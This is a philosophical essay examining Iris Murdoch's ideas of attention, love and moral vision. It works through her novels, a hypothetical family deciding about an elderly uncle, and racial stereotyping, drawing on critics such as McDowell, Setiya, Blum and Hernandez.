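Gallego-Ortiz proposes that imagination, for Murdoch, is a power of interpretation. That seems right, but it doesn't separate imagination from fantasy, because Charles interprets constantly. She quotes Murdoch's description of imagining as reflection that "builds detail, adds colour, conjures up possibilities" beyond the strict facts, and Charles does all of these things. Her remark that we should let reality challenge and revise our images is more useful. Charles hardly lets this happen. He takes Hartley's kindness to mean that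 she loves him, and her weeping to mean that she is afraid to say so.

A more imaginative Charles might have pictured what it was like for a timid woman in her sixties to find a celebrity at her gate, and the argument she would have with her husband, Ben, that night. He might have considered that she was used to Ben and on some days fond of him. He couldn't have known any of this, but imagining it would have given him a reason to ask her and some idea of what she might mean by "no".

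Imagination in this sense doesn't require taking everyone at their word. A woman whose husband hits her may tell her sister that everything is fine, and the sister would be right to wonder. The sister can keep ringing and keep the spare room ready without assuming, as Charles does about Hartley, that the woman has secretly longed for decades to live with her.

### Julius King's experiment

Charles sees Hartley badly, though he believes that he loves her. Julius King, in Murdoch's *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), loves hardly anyone but is very good at seeing other people's vanity. He is a biochemist who gave up working on nerve gas and antibiotic-resistant anthrax. His friend Rupert Foster assures his wife, Hilda, that Julius acted on principle. Julius himself says he got bored, so Rupert's generous view of him may be wrong.

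Rupert is a senior civil servant who has spent eight years writing a book of moral philosophy. Julius thinks Rupert's high-mindedness is mostly self-flattery. He thinks much the same of Morgan, Hilda's sister and Julius's former lover, who has announced that she is going to be free and love people.

He decides, more or less on impulse, to test them. According to Altorf in *Initium ut esset, creatus est homo*, Julius alters some old love letters and uses them to make Rupert and Morgan each believe that the other is passionately in love with them. Either could end the deception by asking a question, but neither does. Julius later says that their "sentimental pussyfooting around" left them too confused to verify anything.

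Hilda concludes that her husband and sister are having an affair. Her son destroys Rupert's book, with some help from Julius. Rupert, drunk, falls into his swimming pool and drowns. In the last chapter Julius is enjoying himself in Paris, where he eats at a restaurant that Rupert recommended.

### What Julius lacks

A defender of Murdoch could reply that Julius sees only part of the truth. *Good Versus Evil in Austen's Mansfield Park* (Dooley, 2009) gives a good deal of evidence for this. Julius expected Rupert and Morgan to drift into an affair and tell a few convenient half-truths, and he claimed that nobody would really suffer. Instead they behaved with delicacy and kindness until the strain of the deceit became too much for them. He also tried to separate Rupert's younger brother, Simon, from his partner, Axel, but failed because Simon eventually told Axel the truth and Axel forgave him.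 Julius admits afterwards that "it all got rather out of hand".

Julius's mistakes mostly come from expecting people to be slightly shabbier than they are, which suggests a bias. The bias is comfortable because it lets him think he is the only person in London without illusions, and contempt can console the ego as well as flattery does. He isn't completely blind to goodness, however. Dooley notes that he admires Hilda and delights in Simon's courage, even when it is directed against him.

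If Julius's mistake is missing part of the truth, Murdoch can still say that seeing truly and seeing lovingly coincide, because a loving observer would have seen what he missed. But love does not reliably reveal the truth, since Hilda loves Rupert and still wrongly believes he is having an affair.

This reply also makes Julius's cruelty depend on his ignorance. If he had known that Rupert would be conscientious to the end and that this would kill him, he might have stopped, or he might have found the experiment more interesting. A man who phones an old woman and pretends to be her grandson, in trouble and short of money, has to understand how much she loves the boy. He sees that her love is good and relies on it to deceive her.

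Murdoch could answer that he doesn't see her fully, because anyone who did would put down the phone. Like Setiya's answer about the torturer, this makes Murdoch's claim true by definition and gives us no reason to expect that looking harder will make a fraudster kinder.

Dooley herself, however, writes that Julius's perceptions are not at fault, and blames "his passion for justice untempered by love". On this view, love is required as well as accuracy, as Katsafanas also thinks. Dooley doesn't quite keep to this view, since she also says that Julius's understanding of human nature is not profound enough. The view easily describes the man on the phone, who sees the old woman's love for her grandson but doesn't care about it.

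But this would require Murdoch to give up more of her view. If two people can see the same woman equally well and only one of them cares about her, the caring must come from something other than seeing. Hare would say that this was already his view, and Murdoch had spent years attacking it. She would also have to drop the claim that "Love is knowledge of the individual", or say that it is true only at an ideal limit that nobody reaches.

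Julius, as Murdoch wrote him, seems to see only part of the truth, but that seems wrong as a general account of clever, cruel people. A weaker claim still holds, which is that contempt and greed limit what a person bothers to find out about someone, and love usually extends it. The man on the phone knows one important thing about the old woman and has no use for the rest. He only needs to be right about her until the money arrives, though he would probably get her wrong over a long acquaintance.

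Tallis Browne, Morgan's estranged husband, is the character in the novel who both sees clearly and loves. He lives in a filthy kitchen, can't finish his lectures and loses every argument. Murdoch told an interviewer that he was the only real saint in her books. He loves Morgan, and he also rightly tells her that her talk about freedom and love is "sickening rot". One such character is enough to make it plausible that accuracy and love can go together, but not that the two must go together.

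Dooley takes Murdoch's ideal to be someone who refuses to judge others, because nobody can know another person well enough to do so. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blum finds a related idea in Murdoch's philosophy, that people are opaque to each other partly because they are so idiosyncratic, apart from anything the ego does. On that view, Julius would have needed more caution even if he had felt no contempt.

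Tallis does judge what Morgan says, so "refuses to judge" is too strong, but he declines to work out who deserves to suffer. When Julius confesses to him, he makes Julius telephone Hilda and tell her the truth, and after Rupert's death he doesn't speculate about anyone's guilt, including his own. Late in the book, Tallis also learns that Julius spent the war in Belsen. Murdoch had taken from Weil the idea that people who suffer tend to pass their suffering on, and that it stops only when someone accepts it without passing it on. That may explain Julius better than any defect in his moral vision.

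### Novels as evidence

Murdoch did not always want readers to treat Julius and Tallis as philosophy. In a 1978 interview with Bryan Magee, she said she felt "an absolute horror" of putting philosophical ideas as such into her novels. She said philosophy got in because she happened to know about it, and that if she had known about sailing ships, she would have put in sailing ships.

Altorf doesn't take this at face value. She points out that Magee began by insisting that philosophical and literary writing were very different, which left Murdoch little room to discuss what they share. A conversation about love also helps a reader interpret a novel in a way that one about sailing would not. And Rupert's ideas resemble those in *The Sovereignty of Good*, which came out a few months after the novel. Altorf thinks Murdoch was criticising her own philosophy, and any other theory that people give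 more authority than it deserves. Rupert sincerely believes that "love tells in the end", and it doesn't occur to him to ask Morgan about a letter.

The novels are better evidence for Murdoch's theory if, as she said, she didn't write them to illustrate it. When a novelist sets out to illustrate a theory, it is no surprise that her characters behave as it predicts. Her novels would be more independent evidence if she simply wrote down how people seemed to her.

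Murdoch decides what happens in her novels, so Rupert's death in *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* is poor evidence that vanity leads to ruin, or even that it would stop two intelligent people from discussing the letters. In his introduction to the novel, Philip Hensher calls the plot "fantastically implausible". He says it would have collapsed if Rupert or Morgan had begun a sentence with "When you said in your letter", and he can't believe that Julius would have ignored that danger. Near the end, a telephone falls apart just when Hilda needs it, which Hensher sees partly as very bad luck.

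Hensher also remarks that Julius's manipulation is close to the novelist's own. Dooley sees a moral problem here, because Murdoch seems to tell readers that nobody knows other people well enough to judge them, yet she can read every mind in the book and has clearly judged Julius.

A novel can still be used to question a claim in moral psychology, as Murdoch used the story of M against Hampshire. If a philosopher claims that nobody could see people acutely and wish them harm, a detailed and coherent portrait of such a man gives us reason to ask why he couldn't exist. The portrait establishes very little about real people, since novelists can also write coherently about things that don't exist, such as ghosts. It carries more weight when a reader recognises something in it from her own life, because her life then provides the evidence and the novelist has suggested where to look. Even this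 recognition is fallible, because people also recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit anybody.

By this measure Charles is better evidence than Julius. Few readers have met anyone who wrecked a marriage because he was bored, so they mostly depend on Murdoch for what goes on inside Julius. Many have known someone who heard a refusal as hesitation, and some have done it themselves, so they can compare Charles with a case they remember. They also have to work Hartley out from what Charles lets slip, and they can make his kind of mistake, for example by finishing the book certain that Ben is a monster when they have only Charles's word for it.

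## A family decision about an elderly relative

In "The Sovereignty of Good Over Other Concepts", Murdoch asked whether a family should look after an elderly relation who makes trouble or ask him to go away. She listed this with similar questions, such as whether to continue an unhappy marriage for the children's sake. She said the right answer comes from love, by which she meant justice, realism and really looking.

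Murdoch gave no details, so suppose Anna's uncle Frank, who is eighty-one, moved in with her family two years ago after his wife died. He complains about the food and tells members of the household what the others have said about them. Anna's husband wants him gone by summer. Her brother David lives an hour away and has never had Frank to stay.

### Weighing two options

Anna could treat this as a choice between keeping Frank and asking him to leave, and list the reasons for each. Frank is old, he has nowhere else he wants to go, and a care home would be expensive. But he causes rows, her son has exams in June, and she is tired. She weighs these reasons and chooses the stronger side. If she follows Hare, she also asks whether she would prescribe the same choice for any family in this position, including one in which she was the old person.

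This is sensible because it stops her making an exception for herself and lets her show the list to her husband, who may think of something she left out.

Murdoch rejected the theory behind it, in which facts are neutral and what to do about them is a separate choice. In *Vision and Virtue*, Hollinshead (2024) traces part of this theory to a distinction between beliefs and desires that philosophers take from Hume. A belief should fit the world, so Anna ought to stop believing that Frank is deaf if a test shows he can hear. When she has a desire, she tries to change the world to fit it. On this theory, belief alone doesn't move anyone to act, so Anna could know that Frank was lonely and do nothing about it if she didn't also want to help him.

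But Anna wrote her list after two years of living with Frank, and when she wrote "he causes rows" she had already judged who starts them. Nothing in the procedure prompts her to check that judgment.

### Looking before choosing

Murdoch would have Anna spend most of her effort looking closely at her family before she writes any list. Anna then notices that Frank passes on gossip mostly at dinner, after days when nobody has spoken to him, and that he has no other news. He is also going deaf, and several of the quarrels began when he misheard somebody. Her son, whose exams she was worried about, plays cards with Frank most evenings and would miss him. Her fifteen-year-old daughter has stopped bringing friends home because Frank makes remarks about their looks. Anna had put that down to her daughter's age.

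Her own resentment is harder to see. Some of it is about Frank, but she comes to think more of it is about David, who rings on Sundays to tell her she is a saint. She directs it at Frank because he is the one at the table.

Looking again has also made Anna notice Frank's remarks to the girls, which are worse than his complaints about the food. She might have missed them if she had set out to think well of him. But she can now book a hearing test, tell Frank that the remarks have to stop, and ask David to take him for part of each month, none of which was on her list.

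Samuel, in *Thin as a Needle, Quick as a Flash*, argues that for Murdoch, having options to choose from is already an achievement. He thinks two standard pictures of agency miss this. Philosophers in Hume's tradition describe the background from which choices come but treat people as mostly passive in forming it, while those in Kant's tradition treat people as active but concentrate on the moment of choice.

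By the time the family talks on Sunday, Anna will probably not feel that she is choosing between two options. Murdoch wrote that when people reach a crucial choice, "most of the business of choosing is already over." The same is true of people who see others unfairly. If Anna had spent two years collecting Frank's offences, the decision would also have felt settled, and Frank would be moving out. Murdoch's claim explains how people come to act as they do, and doesn't by itself recommend anything. But it does make Anna answerable for how she saw Frank over two years of dinners, as well as for what she says on Sunday.

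### Freedom with little left to choose

Murdoch also had an unusual view of freedom. In a passage that Samuel quotes, she called it a function of "the progressive attempt to see a particular object clearly". People usually suppose that someone with more options is freer. But a mother who could never bring herself to read her daughter's diary doesn't seem less free than one who thinks about it and decides against it. Similarly, if Anna sees how frightened Frank is of being sent away, she may find that she can't bring herself to surprise him with the move, though nobody has stopped her. Murdoch said that a will guided like this is closer to "obedience" than to unimpeded movement.

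Sartre's best-known example of freedom is also about a family. In a 1945 lecture, he described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre thought no moral doctrine could settle the choice, and told the student he was free and would have to invent his own answer. He would presumably have told Anna that she is free too, and that although Frank's fear is a fact about him, she decides how much it matters.

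In Hampshire's calmer version, Anna steps back from her feelings, surveys the situation with her reason, and then acts. Murdoch discussed this view in a 1966 review, "The Darkness of Practical Reason". As Blum explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought Hampshire had divided the mind too sharply into a passive part, containing fears and desires, and an active will. She put attention and imagination in neither part. Although Anna can decide to try to look at Frank fairly this evening, she can't make herself find him bearable just by deciding to.

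Murdoch could tell Sartre that years of living with his mother had shaped what "staying" and "leaving" meant to his student before he had to choose, and that he might have been seeing her unfairly. It is less clear what Murdoch could have said if the student already saw both his mother and the war accurately.

Feeling that there is no alternative is also poor evidence that someone sees the situation clearly. A woman whose village expects unmarried daughters to nurse their parents may feel she has nothing to decide because nobody ever helped her picture another life. Murdoch's remark about having no choices applied to people who attend properly, and Anna can't tell from the feeling alone whether she has done so.

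### A brother who sees and stays away

When David visits, he notices before Anna does that Frank is lonely and that she is worn out. He says so kindly, then drives home. His behavior is a problem for Murdoch, who held that true vision leads to right conduct. Hollinshead calls this "the problem of action", and one of her examples is a person who knows it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat but keeps eating it.

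McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gave an answer that owes something to both Aristotle and Murdoch. A kind person, he said, reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it. She acts because of that requirement, so she must be aware of it. She need not think of the act as kind, and may only think that it is the thing to do. If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her act would not count as kind. Her awareness of the requirement therefore explains the act completely. Since a virtue is whatever explains the acts that show it, McDowell concluded that kindness is this sensitivity to what situations require.

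The argument fails if David is aware of exactly what a kind person is aware of, because something besides awareness must then make her act. McDowell replied that David's awareness is not quite the same, because a desire to do something else has clouded it. He added that for a kind person, Frank's loneliness silences her free weekends, meaning that here and now they give her no reason to stay away. She does not weigh the two and find the loneliness heavier. If David still sees free weekends as a reason to stay away, he doesn't fully share her view of the situation.

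This fits David well if he changes the subject whenever Anna mentions the summer, but less well if he says calmly that he knows exactly what it is like for both of them and isn't going to help. McDowell admitted that people can act against what they judge to be the better reason even when nothing clouds their judgment. He denied only that such people see the situation as a virtuous person would, and this follows from his very demanding idea of virtue. Anna took Frank in, but some evenings she longs for an empty house and has to overcome that longing. By McDowell's standard she has self-control but falls short of kindness, which seems hard on her.

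Setiya (2013), in *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, attributes to Murdoch a radical form of internalism, the view that moral reasons are bound up with motivation. If a fact gives someone a decisive reason to act, anyone who fully grasps the fact will be moved to act on it. Being rational is not a further condition, because fully grasping the facts includes being rational. Someone who has grasped them has no need to ask "Why be moral?" Unlike McDowell, Setiya doesn't think the facts must take the form of requirements, so a fact like Frank's loneliness is enough.

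Setiya bases this on a theory of concepts that he traces to Plato. On this theory, every concept comes with norms for using it in thought and action, and people grasp the concept to the degree that they follow those norms. Hollinshead illustrates the idea with the number one. We would doubt that a person understood "1" if she didn't accept that 1 + 1 = 2. We would also doubt that she understood "foolish" if she called a plan foolish but didn't see that as a reason not to carry it out. David can identify lonely people as well as anyone, but on this theory he only partly grasps the concept of loneliness, because grasping it fully would include being moved to act.

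Hollinshead also adapts an example from Mark Hopwood to show how a person's grasp of a concept can deepen. Paul correctly calls himself a chauvinist and is proud of it. After he makes sexist comments at work, his employer sends him to workshops where women describe what misogyny has done to their lives, and women in his own family tell him stories they had never told him before. He becomes ashamed and wants to make amends. It is natural to say that until then he had not really known what chauvinism was.

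Something similar might happen to David if Anna went into hospital and he looked after Frank for a fortnight. If the experience changed him, Setiya's theory would describe him well. If it didn't, Setiya would have to say that David still hadn't fully grasped Frank's loneliness, however well he described it. Setiya's reply about the torturer had the same weakness, since it too could explain away any failure to act.

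A woman with severe depression may understand her father's needs as well as she did in the spring, and cry about them, and still not get out of bed. Hollinshead notes that many internalists allow for exceptions, for instance by saying that people are moved only if they are practically rational. They can say that the illness is interfering with this woman's rationality, but then something other than what she sees makes her different from a woman who gets up. The view that Setiya finds in Murdoch allows no such exception, so it implies that the woman's grasp of her father's needs has weakened since the spring, which is hard to believe.

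Hollinshead thinks Setiya explains why David is not a counterexample, but not how fully grasping something motivates anyone. She proposes that moral understanding, unlike mere knowledge, includes the right emotions, which motivate people. David knows that Frank is lonely, but seeing it doesn't hurt him. This seems the most believable account of David so far. A follower of Hume would welcome it too, since he already holds that action needs a feeling as well as a belief. Hollinshead can answer that the feeling is part of how Anna sees Frank, not something she adds afterwards, but it is hard to think of a case that would decide between the two views.

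Evgenia Mylonaki's *The Individual in Pursuit of the Individual* (2019) takes a third position. She says McDowell and Setiya both read Murdoch as concerned with perceiving reasons, a view she thinks differs deeply from Murdoch's own. For Mylonaki, we perceive an individual person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she adds that perceiving the person can then give rise to reasons. Anna sees Frank himself, grieving and half deaf and unpleasant to teenage girls, before she sees anything she is required to do. This reading fits M's change of heart, which mattered although it led to no action.

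David is less of a problem for Mylonaki. He has noticed Frank's loneliness without fully seeing Frank. Christopher Cordner, whom Hollinshead cites, makes a similar observation about someone who notices another man's shaky confidence but is indifferent to the man. Mylonaki's position, as the encyclopedia reports it, is only that reasons can arise from seeing a person fully, so even if David did see Frank this way and still stayed at home, that would not refute it. But this position explains less than the other two about why Anna picks up the phone and books the hearing test.

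Carpenter, in *It is perfectly obvious that goodness is connected with knowledge*, objects to restating Murdoch in terms of reasons for action. She thinks Murdoch was inviting philosophers to have a different conversation, in which the main moral task is to know reality and be transformed by knowing it. Carpenter acknowledges that Setiya knows his vocabulary is not Murdoch's. She seems right about Murdoch's emphasis. But Murdoch herself asked what to do about the elderly relation, so it is fair to ask how knowing Frank would lead a transformed Anna to do something about him.

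The link between seeing and acting is most plausible as a matter of degree, and Hollinshead reads Murdoch as believing that motives improve as vision does. Samuel quotes Blum's example of Theresa, a manager whose subordinate, Julio, has a painful leg condition. Theresa knows that he is in pain and accepts that the company is legally obliged to accommodate him. Yet she keeps offering him less than he needs, and gives him the impression that he should pull himself together, because she has not fully taken in what the pain means for him. She does part of what the situation calls for because she sees part of it. David, who does at least ring on Sundays, may be like her.

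Even this weaker claim has exceptions. Some people visit a dying parent less often once they understand how ill the parent is, because they can't bear it.

### When everyone has a fair claim

Suppose Anna does attend carefully to her family and wants to act on what she sees. She realises that Frank would probably decline in a care home, and that he knows it. Her daughter ought to be able to bring friends home without dreading it. Her husband has hardly had an evening alone with her for two years. All these claims are fair, and looking harder may only make each seem more pressing. Critics can reasonably complain that attention helps her recognise these claims but not choose between them.

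Murdoch recognised that there would be several people to consider. She wrote that a good man must know about "the existence of other people and their claims", and she asked for a gaze that is just as well as loving. Samuel discusses one failure to do this, which Kate Manne calls "himpathy", meaning excessive sympathy for a man who has done wrong, at the expense of the woman he has wronged. Samuel says we could conclude either that attention is not always good or that himpathy is not really attention, because it is unjust. In Anna's house, Frank looks sad at the table every evening while her daughter is upstairs with the door shut. Anna could easily give all her sympathy to Frank because she can see him. To be just, she has to go upstairs, though that only helps her see the competing claims fairly.

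McDowell points out that kindness can't just be gentleness towards people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right. A truly kind person has to be able to tell when this is so, and therefore also needs to be fair. He concludes that the virtues are all one complex ability to recognise what a situation requires. Perhaps Anna's daughter has a right to be comfortable in her own home, and Frank's hurt feelings about being told off should not count against it.

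McDowell also denies that anyone could write this ability down as a set of rules. However carefully someone drew up the rules, she would eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. Even a simple rule can't guarantee how people will apply it. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, reaches 1000, and continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. Critics who want Murdoch to supply a rule may therefore be asking for more than her rivals can provide. Hare's method requires Anna to prescribe for everyone in a similar situation, but it doesn't specify which features of her family make another situation similar.

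This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there must be a formula. It is less useful to Anna, who is asking for help and may not be virtuous enough to see the answer. The idea of silencing doesn't suit her problem very well either. If she decides Frank has to go, she will have overridden a fair claim of his, and she would be right to feel she still owes him something.

### Duties and political axioms

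In *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992), Murdoch expanded her account to include several "modes of ethical being" that exist together and pull against each other. Attention, and the purifying of one's consciousness that goes with it, was still the most important. Duty was another, and as Blum explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't depend on how well someone sees.

Late one night, after a row, Anna's view of Frank is at its worst. She thinks of telling him that he is going to the seaside for a week, then leaving him in a home there. She doesn't need a loving view of him to know that she mustn't, because it would be a lie. Murdoch thought that duties bring order and calm by holding people back in this way. She agreed with Kant that duties are absolute, but not that they all express one principle. The reason not to lie differs from the reason not to steal, and our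 duties form something like a list. She also recognised that prohibitions restrain people best, since "Don't lie" is a clearer command than "be truthful".

So duties would rule out some of Anna's options, including the seaside trick and spending Frank's savings on a loft conversion. They don't tell her which of the remaining options to choose, and they can conflict. If she promised her aunt that Frank would never go into a home, and she also has a duty to protect her daughter, an unranked list of duties can't settle which comes first. Murdoch also warned that a dutiful man may be "content with too little", and Anna could fulfil every duty on the list while leaving Frank to eat alone in his room.

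Murdoch's third mode consists of axioms, which are roughly the political counterpart of duties. They are fixed public standards, mostly rights, such as the right to vote, the rights of women and the rights of animals. Like duties, they don't form a system. People came to recognise them through historical events that might have gone differently, but Murdoch thought they express real moral insight and now bind everyone. Frank keeps his right to vote no matter how tiresome he is. The rights of women also bear on Anna's situation, because the family assumed that she, not David, would cut her working hours to look after Frank. She could have attended lovingly to Frank for years without questioning this assumption, but a public standard of equality gives her a reason to question it.

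Murdoch wanted to keep personal morality and politics from influencing each other too much. She thought a person should aim at perfection, but a state should aim only to be decent. This was a large change from her 1958 essay "A House of Theory", where she had wanted moral ideals such as the dignity of work to guide social arrangements. Browning (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Morals and Politics*, nevertheless treats the personal and the public in her later book as related parts of a single outlook.

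Murdoch did not develop the idea of axioms very far, and *Murdoch on Ethical Formation in a Changing World* calls her thinking about them original but "somewhat cursory". Alasdair MacIntyre complained in a review of *Metaphysics* that she did not conceive of achieving the Good as a task for people in a community. Anna's case supports him, because she has been trying to improve her own view of Frank when much of the trouble comes from one household doing all the work.

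Blum regards the addition of duty as a substantial amendment, and he seems right, although Murdoch had never dismissed duty. In the lecture where she raised the question of the elderly relation, she accepted that virtue includes dutiful action, but made just vision the background condition for it. In the later book, duty can bind Anna on a night when she has no just vision. Murdoch therefore gave up the idea that everything in morality comes from seeing well. She still held that the quality of a person's consciousness matters most, and M's progress is no less real under the new view.

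Murdoch's earlier claim that someone who attends properly will have no choices is harder to defend. If love, duty and public rights can conflict, Anna might see everyone in the house perfectly and still feel torn. Suppose she has ruled out what is dishonest or unjust and is left with two plans. Frank could stay for another year and spend his weekends at David's, or he could move to a small flat near David, with Anna visiting. Looking more closely might show her which is better, but it might not, and then Sartre would be right that she simply has to choose. She would still have much less to invent than he supposed, and she would know that somebody needs to talk to Frank before dinner wherever he lives.

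## A stranger seen through a stereotype

Anna had two years of dinners to look again at Frank, but people often see a stranger for only a few seconds. George Yancy, a Black American philosopher, describes stepping into a lift where a white woman looks at him with suspicion. He feels that she sees him as "a token of danger, a threat, a criminal". He also describes hearing drivers lock their car doors as he walks past. In *The Racial Veil*, Hernandez uses both scenes to extend Murdoch's ideas to race.

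Yancy could only see the woman from outside, but a hypothetical woman, Helen, can be described from the inside. She has never met the man who gets into the elevator at the second floor. She isn't jealous of him, and he hasn't hurt her pride. She sincerely believes in racial equality. But she grew up on films and news reports in which Black men were mostly dangerous, and he looks threatening to her before she has had time to think. She moves her bag to her other shoulder. Critics press cases like this because Murdoch blamed the ego for most of our blindness, and the ego seems to have little to do with Helen's reaction.

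### What Murdoch can explain

Murdoch can say what is wrong here more easily than her opponents can. For her, the trouble is in how the man looks to Helen, and it would matter even if Helen had not moved her bag, just as M's view of D mattered even though M behaved perfectly towards her. Hare would ask Helen what she prescribes for everyone, but she would say that people should treat strangers alike whatever their race. Hampshire would look for a choice and find only that Helen moved her bag.

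Hernandez begins with a similar observation from Frantz Fanon, who wrote about white people speaking to Black people as adults speak to children. The white speakers say they mean no offence, and Fanon believed them. He thought the insult lay in that lack of intention, in how casually they treated someone as inferior.

Joe Biden called Barack Obama "articulate and bright and clean" during their contest for the 2008 Democratic nomination, then said he had no racist intent. The usual answer is that the remark does harm whatever the speaker intended. Hernandez accepts this but thinks it leaves the speaker confused about what to do differently. Murdoch's approach gives the speaker something to work on, because a man who finds it remarkable that a Black senator is articulate had low expectations before he spoke.

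Helen's picture of the man is also general and stereotyped, traits that Murdoch associated with false pictures. If someone asked her afterwards what he was wearing, she probably couldn't say.

### Whether the ego is involved

Murdoch's explanation of where false pictures come from fits Helen much less well. Fantasy comforts or flatters, but this picture frightens her. She doesn't hold it because it suits her, so she isn't deceiving herself in Murdoch's sense. Unselfing wouldn't obviously help either. Even if Helen had spent the morning watching a kestrel and got into the lift without a thought for herself, the man would still have looked threatening. She also can't start as M did, by admitting that she is jealous.

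Hernandez answers that the ego is involved after all. The picture's content comes from racist ideology, but the anxious self directs attention to it. This account fits some people well. A white worker with an insecure job may see Latino immigrants as stealing his livelihood because he needs somebody to blame. A man with an anti-racist sign in his garden may hear any criticism as an attack on his goodness, and so be unable to look again. M fits too, since her jealousy worked together with a class snobbery that she can hardly have invented.

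The lift case is harder to trace to the ego. Hernandez says the self is involved even in quick mistakes, because they are rooted in the perceiver's social position. But having a social position is not the same as being ruled by the ego. Helen is afraid for herself because the man already looks dangerous to her. A Black woman who grew up watching the same films might tense up too, though she would have no racial privilege to protect.

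The ego therefore seems to explain why people cling to a stereotype after someone has challenged it better than it explains why they held it to begin with. *Iris Murdoch, Philosopher*, a 2012 collection of essays, contains differing views on whether Murdoch's stress on the ego hides social obstacles. A review of the book suggests that her work might help to show how often personal and social obstacles depend on each other. M is a good example of this interdependence, but Helen is not.

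### What forms people without their help

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Blum thinks this gap comes from a tension within Murdoch's own view. She said that attention imperceptibly builds up "the structures of value round about us", and here she meant our efforts to attend, successful or not. But she also thought that fantasy and selfish desire have great power over the mind. These must also give people values and ways of seeing, mostly bad ones, without anyone directing the process. Her psychology should have led her to say that much of a person's fabric of being forms passively, but she made the attending that we partly control its main source.

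Society is another passive source. Diana Meyers calls the images of social groups that circulate in a culture "figurations". They cover class, religion, age, occupation and neighbourhood as well as race, and they nearly always carry a value judgment. People seldom choose them and often don't know they have them. Blum adds that figurations affect how we respond to strangers much more than private fantasies do. Murdoch wrote mainly about relatives, lovers and friends, which may be partly why she overlooked figurations.

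Blum also thinks Murdoch conflated two claims when she said that moral life goes on continually. One is that people are morally active between their choices, because they keep attending and imagining. The other is that their characters are always forming. Character can form even when a person is not morally active. At fifteen, half asleep in front of a crime drama, Helen was learning whom to fear, though she was doing nothing that Murdoch would call moral activity.

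Murdoch came close to seeing this. In 1966 she wrote that the world we see already contains our values, and that we may be unaware of the "slow delicate processes of imagination and will" that put them there. Blum quotes the sentence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Iris Murdoch* and remarks that "will" makes the process more active. But the crime drama influenced Helen with very little involvement of her will.

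Someone might object that the stereotype is no more a part of Helen than a cold would be. Murdoch herself recognised a difference between a fear we can accept as ours and one that merely besieges us, and Helen would disown this one. Blum answers that if a stereotype substantially affects how someone sees the members of a group, and she has not tried to get rid of it or offset its effect, it belongs to her moral being. That seems right, and it is fairer to Helen than blaming her for what she watched at fifteen. It doesn't settle what to say about a woman who has tried for years and still tenses up. (Researchers disagree about how much unconscious bias explains, but Blum's argument needs only the modest claim that images like this affect what some people see.)

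Martha Nussbaum's *When She Was Good*, in The New Republic, makes the broader complaint that Murdoch's characters nearly always come to grief through something universal about the ego, and almost never through the prejudice or misogyny of a particular society. Murdoch's journals quite often mention how hard it was to be a woman at Oxford, yet she does little to explain how sexism distorts what people see. Race hardly comes up, apart from an erotic longing for Jews and anxiety about them. Nussbaum also accuses Murdoch of hinting that the search for justice is superficial compared with each person's struggle for self-perfection, and calls this a "hopelessly egoistic vision of life".

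The last charge goes too far. Murdoch wrote about the Vietnam war, the nuclear bomb and state education, and she argued for women's equality and against the laws on homosexuality. But Nussbaum and Blum are still right that she left injustice out of her theory of how people see each other.

Alasdair MacIntyre praised *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* as a "salutary and needed reminder" of the power of Murdoch's Platonism, in a passage reprinted in The American Conservative's *You Can't Escape Metaphysics*. But he thought she had missed that the transformation of the self "has to be a transformation of social relationships". Helen could work on her view of Black men for a year while the only ones she meets on her street are delivering parcels. The evening news would undo some of her work each day. On MacIntyre's view, she and her neighbours would have to change how they live as well as how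 they see other people.

### Convention and self-criticism

Murdoch did name one social obstacle, convention, which she discussed alongside neurosis in several essays of the late 1950s. Margaret Holland has written about the two as obstacles to moral freedom. Bridget Clarke explains them in a short 2025 book on Murdoch, which opens with *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought*. The neurotic person is anxiously wrapped up in himself, while the conventional person relies too much on what everybody thinks, which Clarke calls groupthink. Murdoch believed each condition makes the other worse. When a self-absorbed man does try to think about someone else, he has only conventional opinions to go on.

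Clarke's example comes from Jamaica Kincaid's novel *Lucy*. Mariah, a warm and wealthy woman, speaks of Gus, who has always done jobs for her family, as if he belonged to her like a memory. She is fond of him, but if he wanted to retire early, someone in the grip of convention or neurosis might see only disloyalty. Lucy, Mariah's nanny, notices what is missing: "Still, he was a real person."

Blum replies that the idea of convention is too general to capture the powerful images of particular groups that stop people from seeing the members of those groups. Helen may dislike groupthink and hold unusual opinions about art and politics that she worked out for herself, yet still have absorbed this one image.

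Clarke's earlier essay, *Iris Murdoch and the Prospects for Critical Moral Perception* (2012), offers a better reply. It addresses the charge that an ethics based on virtue must be uncritically conservative because it gives a good person no standard outside her own society's norms. Clarke agrees that Murdoch provides no outside standpoint, but argues that she provides considerable resources for criticising the status quo. Attention can include criticism of the concepts one attends with. M does a little of this when she suspects herself of being "conventional" as well as jealous, which gives her a reason to distrust the word "common" itself and not only her use of it for D.

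In one of Hernandez's examples, two friends are walking in a park when a Latino family ahead of them turns off the path near a police officer. One friend says that they must be "illegals" avoiding the police. The other asks why he thinks they are immigrants, and suggests that they may have always meant to go that way or that the police may have harassed them before. The first friend doesn't need a standpoint outside his society to see these possibilities, since he already knows that people stroll in parks and that police officers sometimes harass Latinos.

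A person's existing beliefs can also show that he is at fault. In another of Hernandez's cases, a man leaving a university toilet mistakes a Mexican-American professor for a cleaner and says that it needs more paper, then realises his mistake and is mortified. His embarrassment shows that he already believed Mexican-Americans can be professors.

Clarke is right that Murdoch leaves room for this kind of criticism, and Blum doesn't deny it. But a person also needs a reason to begin. M had one, because she knew that mothers-in-law get jealous. Helen gets out at the fifth floor and forgets about the man, and nothing has made her doubt what she saw. Hernandez, drawing on Alia Al-Saji, adds that racial perception is hard to correct because it comes with an explanation for whatever the perceiver finds. The friend in the park thinks he is reporting what the family did, not interpreting it.

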